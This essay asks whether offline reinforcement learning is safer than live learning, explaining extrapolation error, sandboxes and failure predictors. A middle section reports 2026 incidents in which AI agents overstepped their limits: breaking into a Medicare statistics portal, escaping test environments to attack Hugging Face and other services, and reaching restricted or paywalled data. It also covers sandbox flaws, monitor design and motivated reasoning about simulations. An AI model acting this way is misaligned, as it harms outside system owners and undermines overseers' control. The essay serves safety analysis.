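# Is Learning Without Live Interaction Safer for Capable AI Systems?

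## What learning without live interaction means, and why it is thought safer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. In its usual form, online learning, the program acts, observes the results and adjusts itself, and some of these trials go badly. In offline learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and gathers no new data while it trains. It acts in the real world only when somebody puts it to use. Papers on offline learning regularly give safety as a reason for using it, and their standard examples are medicine, robotics and self-driving cars.

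A home heating system illustrates the main terms. Every 15 minutes, a controller reads the time and the indoor and outdoor temperatures, then turns the boiler on or off. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose between on and off based on those readings. The reward might be comfort minus the cost of gas. Suppose the household has operated the boiler by hand for two winters, while a meter logged every reading, every use of the switch and what the temperature did next. The log is the dataset. The household is the behaviour policy, which means whatever person or system produced the recorded actions. A behaviour policy need not be a person or be competent. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, fixed rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained programs among the possibilities.

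Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the standard tutorial, write each entry of the dataset as (s, a, s′, r): a situation, an action, the situation that followed, and the reward. The goal is the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where t counts the steps and γ, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over what happens when π itself is in charge. Most of the difficulty comes from there. The household's choices produced the data, and the controller's choices will produce the score. If nobody ever left the boiler off on a freezing night, the log has poor coverage of that choice: it hardly contains the situation and action in question. An online learner could find out by trying it, perhaps at the price of a burst pipe. An offline learner has no way to test such a "what if"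 prediction, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. It could simply copy the household, a method called behaviour cloning, but then it has little prospect of heating the house any better than the household did.

The terms in this field overlap. "Off-policy" methods can learn from actions that some other policy chose, but many of them keep collecting data as they train. "Batch" learning can mean learning from one fixed dataset or from a series of instalments. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" only for learning from a fixed dataset with no further collection, as Levine and colleagues do. This narrow sense is the useful one for a question about safety because it specifies exactly what the program can interact with and when.

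### Where a system meets the world

There are four such points: data collection, training, testing and deployment. Offline learning closes only the training one for certain.

Someone has to act before there is a record to learn from. In the medical example that Levine and colleagues give, the dataset consists of real patients' treatment histories, including the actions their physicians chose. Any harm from those treatments has already happened. Collecting data adds no further harm of this kind when the record is a by-product of something people were doing anyway. But if a developer commissions risky new recordings, the developer is responsible for the resulting harm, as it would be for any other harm it caused.

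"Live interaction" means actions during training or testing that reach real people, websites or machines. Testing has to be included because a model can affect the outside world during a test even if it learns nothing from it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had submitted real forms on websites during tests and internal use.

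Even the strictest offline learner is eventually deployed in the real environment, because the purpose of training is good performance there. The start of deployment can be less obvious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company document of November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment. A model that a company's staff use for real work is already acting in the real environment, whether or not the public has heard of it.

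### Three arrangements called "offline"

Learning from a fixed record is one of them. The program takes no actions during training.

A program can also learn by acting in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, which is a stored or simulated copy of the world. For example, it can follow a link, get a page from the copy and learn from the result. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. In algorithmic terms this is still online learning, including trial and error, and the safety comes from keeping the program's actions inside the copy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recommended exploring in simulation because it leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary because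 simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the sandbox the most straightforward answer to dangerous exploration, but lists problems with it, including the gap between simulation and reality and developers' reduced control over what a system learns from if it keeps exploring after release.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer freezes them by no longer updating them after release. A model that learned through live trial and error, however reckless, can still be released with frozen weights. Its behaviour can also still change after release. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a system can adapt once training is over. In-context learning, where behaviour shifts with what the system has just observed, changes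 no parameters, and neither does planning over imagined futures. Test-time training changes them temporarily, and online fine-tuning changes them permanently.

Four familiar kinds of training fall into different places.

| Training | What the system learns from | Does it act during training? | Whom the training reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | A fixed record of existing text | No | Nobody |
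| Training on stored preference comparisons | A fixed record of paired answers, with the one a person preferred | No | Nobody, once the raters have finished |
| Reinforcement learning in a sandbox | The results of its own actions in a closed environment | Yes | Nobody, while the sandbox holds |
| Recommender retrained daily on its own logs | Each night a fixed record; over weeks, the results of its own recommendations | Yes, through the version in service | Every user |

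Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, is close to behaviour cloning, with the people who wrote the text as the behaviour policy. Preference comparisons are a fixed record if they were collected before training. If a developer asks people to compare new answers from the model during training, the learning is online, although only the raters are exposed to those answers.

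A recommender that is retrained every night can learn offline in each run and still be learning online over a month. Each run meets the definition of offline learning because it trains a new model on a fixed file. But the previous day's model chose what people saw, so it helped cause the clicks in that file. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. It closely resembles what Levine and colleagues depict as classic off-policy learning, where each new policy adds data to the store on which its successor trains.

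### The case for safety

The simplest argument is that nobody is harmed during training. Online learners explore by trying actions that don't look best, in order to learn about them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, because they pick actions at random or treat untried ones as promising. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimates that a standard deep reinforcement learning program makes around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, with jumping off a cliff as the typical example. Such mistakes are harmless in a video game, but Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to use a partially trained policy on patients. The claim that training harms nobody is true almost by definition when a system learns from a fixed record. In a closed environment, it is true only to the extent that the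 system is actually contained. Freezing a system's weights has no bearing on whether training is harmful.

A less obvious claim is that the learner cannot influence the world it learns from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the reasoning behind it. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its audience, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. If the data are a fixed set of independent samples, the program's outputs cannot alter the next sample, so training cannot reward it for changing the audience.

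Krueger and colleagues warn that this protection is potentially brittle, and they built a small test to show how it can fail. A program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the right answer for each is zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them reduces the variation in the other on later steps, which makes future predictions easier. Learners passed the test under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best. With this loop, learners could fail the test at high rates, although the scoring rule had not changed.

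That experiment was not offline learning, because the data changed in response to the predictions. But a company that trains ten versions of a model on stored data, tries them all on live users and keeps the one that gets the most clicks has created a similar outer loop. The claim about influence can be true of each training run but false of the process of choosing between the resulting models.

The remaining claim is that people can inspect the finished system before release. Ni and colleagues sum up classical offline learning as learning once and deploying as-is, so the system that people inspect is the one that goes into use. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026), which proposes updating the policy during use, concedes that this makes it harder to audit than a fixed one. This advantage comes more from frozen weights than from the fixed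 record, though, since a developer could also train a system live, stop, inspect it and then release it. Offline learning adds the chance to inspect the system before it has affected anyone. But the most informative inspection is usually to run the system, which is live interaction again unless it happens in a closed environment.

### Safer over what period?

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts two dangers. Online learning can be unsafe because it explores, and offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot check its extrapolations. The danger in offline learning includes extrapolation error, which is a wrong value estimate for an action that rarely appears in the data. Comparing the two dangers requires a measure that covers both.

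*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes inherently safe design, an idea from safety engineering, as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, as when a builder keeps hydrogen out of an airship. Offline learning excludes exploration from training, but unlike the builder, it may not remove the hazard for good, because the system may well make the avoided mistakes after release. One way of training should therefore count as inherently safer than another if it leads to less total harm across training and deployment.

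Which kind of learner causes fewer failures overall can depend on how much the system is used. In an invented example, an online learner causes 20 failures in training and then 1 per 1,000 uses, while an offline learner causes none in training and then 3 per 1,000 uses. All failures are equally bad. After N uses the totals are 20 + N/1,000 for the online learner and 3N/1,000 for the offline learner, which are equal at 10,000 uses, with 30 failures each. After 1,000 uses the offline learner has caused 3 failures and the online learner 21, but after 100,000 uses the offline learner has caused 300 and the online learner 120. A clinic that used the system on 500 patients a year would take twenty years to reach 10,000 uses, while a popular chatbot would reach that number within hours.

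The break-even point is the number of training failures divided by the difference between the two failure rates, so small changes in the rates can move it a lot. If the offline learner failed 1.1 times per 1,000 uses instead of 3, break-even would come at 200,000 uses. Repair matters even more. If the developer notices the first three failures after 1,000 uses and brings the offline system down to 1 per 1,000, its total after N uses is 2 + N/1,000, and the online learner never catches up. But that repair is itself learning from live experience, and it depends on somebody noticing the failures. A perfect closed environment would do better than either, with all 20 training failures affecting nobody and 1 failure per 1,000 uses afterwards. How close a real copy gets to that has to be tested.

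*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that efforts to maximise aggregate returns often obscure risks to certain individuals, and the same is true of minimising aggregate failures. The example also gives the failure rates, which nobody has in advance. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The online learner's developer has at least watched it fail, while the offline learner's developer may discover its rate of 3 per 1,000 only after it has failed people.

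The totals show which method did better, and tracing when each harm occurs helps explain why. Offline learning removes a risk if the harm would have happened under online learning and now happens at no stage. For example, the heating controller doesn't turn off anyone's boiler at midnight in January to record the result. Offline learning defers a risk if the mistake moves from training into use. Suppose the log contains no night below minus fifteen. An online learner might encounter its first such night during training, with an engineer standing by, while the offline learner encounters it after installation, possibly in ten thousand houses at once.

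Offline learning creates a risk if the harm has no counterpart under online learning. Suppose a gap in the log leads the program to rate "boiler off" far too highly on freezing nights. An online learner with the same wrong estimate would try it, detect the bad result and stop. An offline learner with frozen weights would turn the boiler off every freezing night. The first burst pipe is a deferred harm, since the online learner could have caused it too, but the later ones are created by the lack of correction. Something similar happens if the household changes its habits because it relies on the controller. This is a case of performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the people it is about.

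In the invented example, offline learning avoids 20 training failures but leads to 2 more failures per 1,000 uses than online learning. After 5,000 uses, that makes 10 extra failures, so on balance offline learning has removed half of the 20. After 10,000 uses, the extra failures exceed 20. Offline learning can have deferred at most 20 failures, so it must have created the rest.

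## Harm done during training, and what a closed environment prevents

Those 20 training failures were imaginary, but real online learners fail too, and care can't completely remove the cause. A program that always takes the action it currently rates highest will never discover that it has underrated another, so it has to explore, and it can't predict which trials will go badly. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trace robots' training accidents to this need to explore in *Failure-Aware RL*. An arm that varies its movements in order to improve will sometimes break a fragile object or knock one out of reach, and a person then has to fix the problem.

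How much harm a bad trial does depends on what the program can do and how far its actions reach. The heating controller has two possible actions and runs one boiler. A robot arm can break anything near it. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, can write and run programs, and on the open internet it can reach any machine that accepts its connections.

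Skill also changes what an agent tries. Random keystrokes do very little to a website, but a skilled agent tries actions that are likely to work, including ways past obstacles put there on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this in tests of hacking ability, which reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. If the target is offline or the task has no solution, agents will often look for another way to finish, and may go outside the exercise to do it. Developers also run such tasks an enormous number of times. If an agent does something harmful once in a hundred million runs, a billion runs will produce about ten cases.

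An agent that explores live can do more harm during training as its ability and reach grow, while one that learns from a fixed record does none. This is the best argument for offline learning, and it is much stronger for an agent that can break into computers than for a program that plays video games.

### The incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later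 told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It is unclear whether the breach happened during training or testing, because OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places it "during internal training and evaluation" without separating the two.

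The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, in what SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* describes as internal experiments on what OpenAI's models could do. The law firm Sparke Helmore dates OpenAI's disclosure of it to 21 July. The models got out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI had not named those four when Forlini (2026) wrote *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The two-week pause covered only some of OpenAI's training, and on 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also judged that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

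Anthropic's incidents that summer also happened during testing. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had an unintended internet connection. A Claude model also took unauthorised actions in a separate July test, for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

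The clearest training case was on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI got online during a training run, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and on 23 October it announced that it would train its most advanced models only on stored web content. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, describes the model's access as brief and limited, and neither article names an outside victim. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the cases with names and dates are a small part of the total.

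Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. Besides submitting the forms that Southern reported, Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw and reached data that a website kept behind a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the July incidents. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

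Which rule would have helped in an incident depends on whether it arose in training or in testing, and on whether the developer had meant the model to be online. The difference between training and testing doesn't matter to the owner of the website.

| Incident | Stage | Was the model meant to have live access? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Training or evaluation | Apparently yes |
| Hugging Face and four other services, disclosed in July | Testing | No |
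| Three cases that Anthropic reported on 30 July | Testing, in an outside company's environment | No |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Training | No |
| Websites in Anthropic's October report | Testing and internal use | Apparently yes |

A ban on live access would address the Medicare breach and the October cases that arose in tests. In the other three rows, the developers already intended to keep the model off the internet, but the environment failed to do so, and a ban would depend on that containment working. Neither company's decision covers internal use, since OpenAI's applies to frontier training and Anthropic's to evaluations. Staff who give a model real work usually need it to have access to real systems.

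### How far a closed environment protects

A model that trains on a stored copy of the web still learns by acting, but its mistakes affect the copy instead of live websites. As long as the environment stays closed, the model can fill in a form thousands of times without bothering anyone.

A closed environment stops a model from carrying out a harmful act during training, but the model may still learn the tendency and act on it after release. Anthropic found that defective training environments, such as those with tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. These environments can have this effect even without an internet connection.

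Containment has a mixed record. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack its new defences, and they found flaws. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that its agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing, but it expects future models to find flaws that it does not yet know about. KSL reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

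The difference between a closed environment and a fixed record matters more as models improve. A program that takes no actions in training has no way to escape. A program that acts inside a sandbox gets better at acting, which makes it more useful but also harder to contain. The sandbox therefore has to improve at least as fast as the model, and that costs money. Forlini reports that the safeguards OpenAI announced in August added an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

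Some connections to the outside also remain. Kitson explains that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because certain monitoring and testing processes need external links. Cutting these links would close some possible routes out, but it would also make it harder for people to see what the model is doing. OpenAI says the ban is meant to last until better safeguards exist.

### What a stored copy cannot supply

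A live website may block a visitor who sends requests too quickly, and a clerk who receives a strange form may call someone about it. A stored page returns the same content no matter who requests it or how often, so an agent trained on stored pages sees none of these reactions unless the developers simulate them. It might learn to complete a sensitive form without ever experiencing a consequence of sending one, and nobody would react to its forms until after release.

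Simulated environments also create a difficulty that live training would not have. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, the prompts described the models' surroundings as simulated, but the models then came across signs that they had reached the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis is that they may have interpreted those signs in a way that fitted the prompt, a failure it calls motivated reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to solve the exercise. The set-up made things worse, since in one case the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website.

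If that diagnosis is right, using closed environments helped create the risk. An action that would be reasonable against a fictional company is an attack if the company is real, and a model that has often been told "this is only a simulation" has some reason to discount evidence that it isn't. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as an order not to access the internet, rather than as claims about the environment. If the internet connection turns out to be live, a claim that there is none would be false, but the order would still apply.

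Most material in a copy of the web is a by-product of things people were doing anyway, but records of failure are harder to find. Few people carefully log all the ways a glass can be dropped, for example, so a developer who wants a program to recognise failures may have to produce them.

### Limited live learning with a failure predictor

Li and colleagues use offline-to-online learning, in which a robot first learns from a fixed record and then improves through practice in the real world. They add a system that tries to predict and prevent failures during the practice. They define a failure as something that needs a person to intervene, such as an object leaving the workspace or hitting a wall.

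The offline stage produces three components from three sets of demonstrations. A task policy learns from successful attempts. A recovery policy learns from demonstrations of getting out of trouble just before a failure. A world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, trains on both successes and failures. For the real robot, each kind of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes to collect, or 30 to 60 minutes in total per task. People steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet later, so some failures happened earlier, during data collection, when a person controlled the arm and had chosen what to put in front of it.

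During live practice, the task policy proposes an action and the world model imagines the next H steps. It adds up the predicted chances of failure,

C = Σ γⁱ P(failure i steps from now), for i = 0 to H,

where γ gives less weight to failures further off. If C stays below a set threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over. The robot learns from what happens either way, but only the task policy changes. The other two components stay frozen, and in the case of the recovery policy the reason is that failure data are scarce.

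On a real robot arm, training with the predictor led to an average of 73.1% fewer failures than the same kind of training without it, across three tasks with 50 practice attempts each. In simulation, the average reduction was 43.6% across four tasks, which still left between about 880 and 3,390 attempts with a failure per million steps, depending on the task. That rate may be acceptable when a failure means a puck sliding off a table, but it would not be acceptable for break-ins to government websites.

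When the researchers replaced the world model with a simpler estimate of risk, failures in a simulated football task rose by 92%. They also tried three established safe-learning methods, starting each from the same pretrained policy. In a task that involved pushing a puck while keeping it inside a bounded area, the best of the three ended with an average score of 421, compared with 4,594 for the new method. Failure counts need to be read alongside scores like these because a learner can avoid failure by hardly learning anything.

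Live practice also made the robot more consistent than training on the fixed record alone. In the real-world task of pushing an object around a wall, its average score rose only from 350 to 364, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, fell from 123 to 14. A robot trained only offline would have been deployed with the larger spread.

If the hypothetical online learner could cut its 20 training failures by the same 73.1%, it would cause about 5.4 and break even with the offline learner after roughly 2,700 uses instead of 10,000. For a widely used system, a little supervised live learning could then easily be the safer choice overall. This calculation assumes that the failures are of the kind the predictor catches and that all failures are about equally bad, so a few catastrophic ones among the 5.4 would invalidate it.

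Both assumptions look weaker for software agents. Li and colleagues prove that if safe actions are better for the task on average, replacing risky actions with safe ones improves the robot's score. The improvement grows with how often the robot would have taken a risk and how much better the safe actions are. The condition is plausible when hitting the vase also spoils the push. In the Medicare case, however, the forbidden action yielded data on the subject the agent had to research. An agent rewarded for such results can gain from every break-in that the predictor misses, so practice may push it towards the kinds of break-in that the predictor tends to miss.

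For hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When it built a similar one for reinforcement learning, it had to change the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. OpenAI's August procedures work more slowly. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent already inside somebody else's system could therefore keep doing harm for up to an hour after it is detected.

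A robot's failures are also easy to label, since a camera can detect when the ball crosses the line. But unauthorised access can look like ordinary research until someone checks what the agent had permission to read. OpenAI's security team may have taken as long as eight weeks to identify the Medicare breach, and until it did, no failure predictor could have learned from that example.

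## How offline learning overvalues actions it has never seen

Like a failure predictor, an offline learner gets no information about cases missing from its examples, but it often has to estimate the value of the missing actions anyway. Q-learning, a standard way of learning from recorded decisions, tends to overestimate these values and then choose actions based on them.

### How one guess spreads

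The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount γ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and goes through the dataset over and over. For each entry (s, a, s′, r), it makes the update

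Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over every action a′ that is possible in the next situation s′. The right-hand side is the target. It adds the recorded reward to the discounted value of the best next action. This means that Q-learning builds one estimate out of another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

Suppose the heating controller is learning from a freezing night when the household left the boiler on. The log contains the reward at 11 pm and the temperatures at 11.15, but not the value of the best action at 11.15. To find that value, a neural network estimates the values of "on" and "off", and the algorithm takes the higher one, even though nobody ever turned the boiler off on such a night. An estimate for "off" that is too low has no effect, but if the estimate is high enough to exceed the one for "on", its error enters the target for 11 pm. Later passes through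 the log carry the error back to 10.45, then to 10.30, and so on.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation selects the optimistic errors and bootstrapping propagates them. Even if the network's guesses are too high as often as they are too low, the ones that maximisation selects will tend to be too high. *SMAC* (2026) points out that the inflated values can then train the policy to choose bad actions.

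### Stay or jump

An invented example with one situation and two actions shows how large this overvaluation can become. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same situation, so with γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. "Jump" gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, so it is worth −10. The log contains only "stay", so the network has to extrapolate a value for "jump", and the result is always 1.2 times its estimate for "stay". All estimates start at zero.

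| Update | Estimate for "stay" | Guess for "jump" | Estimate for "stay" if the maximum covers only logged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.90 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 5.41 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 10.64 | 12.76 | 5.70 |
| 50 | 574 | 689 | 9.95 |

The maximum always selects "jump", so each update sets the estimate for "stay" to 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × its old value. Since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 is greater than 1, the estimate grows without limit, passing the true value of 10 at the eighth update. The policy prefers "jump" from the first update onwards, and the log contains no data that would correct this preference.

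If the maximum covers only logged actions, the estimate for "stay" converges to the correct value, 10. But the network's estimate for "jump" would still be 12, so the policy must also choose only from logged actions.

An online learner would start with the same mistake, but it would jump once, lose 10 and record the result. If its network can learn the two values separately, its estimate for "jump" falls to −10 and its estimate for "stay" rises to 10. The offline policy's weights are frozen, so it jumps at the start of every episode after release, just as the mistrained heating controller turns the boiler off every freezing night.

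A smaller exaggeration is harder to notice. If the network's estimate for "jump" is 1.05 times its estimate for "stay", the multiplier is 0.945 and the estimate for "stay" settles at about 18.2. The estimate then equals its target, so the training error is zero, but the policy still chooses "jump". A developer who watches for runaway values would catch the first case but miss this one.

Real networks link the values of distant actions in this way. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a simple two-layer network's prediction at one point could change its prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. When raising an estimate raises its target even more, the gap between them widens with each update, which they call self-excitation. They derived a measure of this effect that indicates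 whether training will diverge. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would diverge at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step. Their analysis leaves out the slow-moving copies of the network that practical systems use to steady the targets.

### Three causes and the Hopper experiments

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes. The simplest is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing close to the action, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. The second is model bias, which arises when outcomes are partly random and the dataset has too few of them. If the household did turn the boiler off on two freezing nights and no pipe burst, the log makes "off" look safe. The third, training mismatch, can occur even with enough data. Training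 minimises the average error over the dataset, so the network becomes most accurate for the situations and actions recorded most often, which may not be the ones that come up most under the new policy.

They demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their learning algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose actions that the first rates highly. An agent learned offline from each of three datasets:

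- **Final buffer:** everything another agent had experienced during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data diverse.
- **Concurrent:** the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents trained on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- **Imitation:** a million steps recorded from an agent that had already learned to hop well.

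In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent dataset gives the cleanest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap was large in every trial. When the agent in control overrated an action, it soon took that action and the result corrected the estimate. The offline agent had different errors because it started from a different initial policy, and those errors went untested.

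When trained on an expert's data, the offline agent quickly began to take actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn. An expert's record contains few bad actions and therefore little evidence that they are bad. So a spotless safety record is poor training data for Q-learning, although it would suit a program that simply copied the expert.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the identical-data comparison on 57 Atari video games. The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data, in the same order, that the active agent had learned from. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. The passive network strongly overestimated some of its values in only about 12 of the games, so an agent can fail without strong overestimation.

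The researchers then tested how much of the failure came from bootstrapping. They gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, which removed the overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap. In another test, they froze a trained agent and trained an exact copy of it on the data the frozen agent continued to produce. The copy started out playing well but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. It failed just as badly when they trained it to predict the recorded returns without bootstrapping. Its estimates were good for the actions the frozen agent usually took and poor for the rest, and a few overrated actions were enough to ruin its play. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the problem is caused by how a network extrapolates from data with poor coverage, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

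The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play. That is encouraging for developers who can allow limited live practice, but in these games the gap disappeared only when the agent's own play made up half of the data.

### Limits that apply to every algorithm

These experiments show that particular algorithms fail, but a better one might succeed. Two theoretical results set limits on every offline algorithm. Both concern worst cases, so they show that some problems are extremely hard to learn offline, but not how common those problems are.

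Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studies offline learning under very favorable conditions. The dataset covers the best fixed set of situations and actions that could be chosen knowing the whole class of problems, but not which one the learner will face. For each situation and action in the set, the learner receives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what comes next, as if it had infinitely many samples. The action value is a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner has only d weights to find. Even so, on some problems it needs roughly (1/(1−γ))ᵈ data points, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ten features, that is about ten billion. Some of these problems are easy for an online learner, which can use each result to choose its next trial.

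In these problems bootstrapping is the root of the difficulty, because it can erase information. Take a single feature that never exceeds 1 in size and has an unknown weight θ. Suppose an action with feature 0.9 leads to a situation where the next action has feature 1. Their values are 0.9θ and θ, so the update requires

0.9θ = r + 0.9 × θ,

which means the reward r is 0 whatever θ may be. A perfect record of this action reveals nothing about the weight. With one feature, it would be enough to record an action whose feature is above 0.9. With many features, the informative actions can be confined to a tiny region whose location is unknown. A fixed dataset would have to cover every place where that region might be, while an online learner can use early results to find it. Zanette's result applies to tasks without a fixed end. When a task lasts exactly H steps, d × H well-chosen exact observations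 are enough.

No dataset can fully cover what the possible policies might do in Zanette's problems, so poor coverage could still be the cause. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues rule that out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their setting, the data include every situation and action that any policy can reach, at least one-sixteenth as often as that policy would reach it. There are only two actions, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for any given policy.

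Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of S, the number of possible situations. With fewer, it will fall far short of the best policy on some problem. A thousandfold increase in S therefore multiplies the minimum by ten, and S has no upper limit. Known methods avoid this requirement if the learner can interact with the environment, starting from the situations in the dataset.

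The obstacle here is over-coverage, meaning the dataset contains situations no policy can reach. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes records of it sitting on a shelf. The robot would never get there by itself, but the algorithm cannot detect this, so the records distort its estimates. Foster and colleagues also prove a weaker limit for data that real policies could have produced. The minimum amount of data required still grows with the number of situations, up to a ceiling exponential in the coverage ratio or in 1/(1−γ), a rough measure of how far ahead rewards matter.

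Stronger assumptions make offline learning tractable. One combination Che lists is full coverage, linear value functions for every policy, and data that contains complete trajectories instead of separate steps. The number of trajectories guaranteed to be enough then grows only polynomially, but with the seventh power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 128.

Collecting more data of the same kind may therefore help little. A million more records of "stay" contain no information about "jump". If the household turns the boiler off on one freezing night in ten thousand, another ten thousand freezing nights will add about one example of it. Che notes that the bias from a network that can't represent the target doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Zanette's learner already has the equivalent of unlimited samples for everything in its dataset.

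Data gathered through exploration can help a great deal. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes work by Yarats and colleagues in which agents explored without any reward and the researchers later labelled the data for particular tasks. Ordinary algorithms trained on this data outperformed specialised offline ones. Collecting such data from real boilers, though, would require turning the heating off on a freezing night.

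### How researchers measure the error now

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares logged actions with the actions that the network rates highest. It measures how far each lies from the centre of the allowed range, as a share of the greatest possible distance. In a Hopper dataset, the logged actions averaged 0.62 and the top-rated ones 0.95. In three other datasets, the logged actions averaged between 0.81 and 0.84 and the top-rated ones 0.98 or 0.99. Although the networks had trained only on logged actions, they gave their highest ratings to actions close to the limits of what the robot could do.

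According to the paper, common networks extend the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. If values are rising there, the most extreme action gets the highest rating. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and prevented divergence in Yue and colleagues' tests, only lowered the Hopper figure from 0.95 to 0.94. An action far from the data isn't necessarily bad, but distance from the data shows how often the policy would be relying on a guess.

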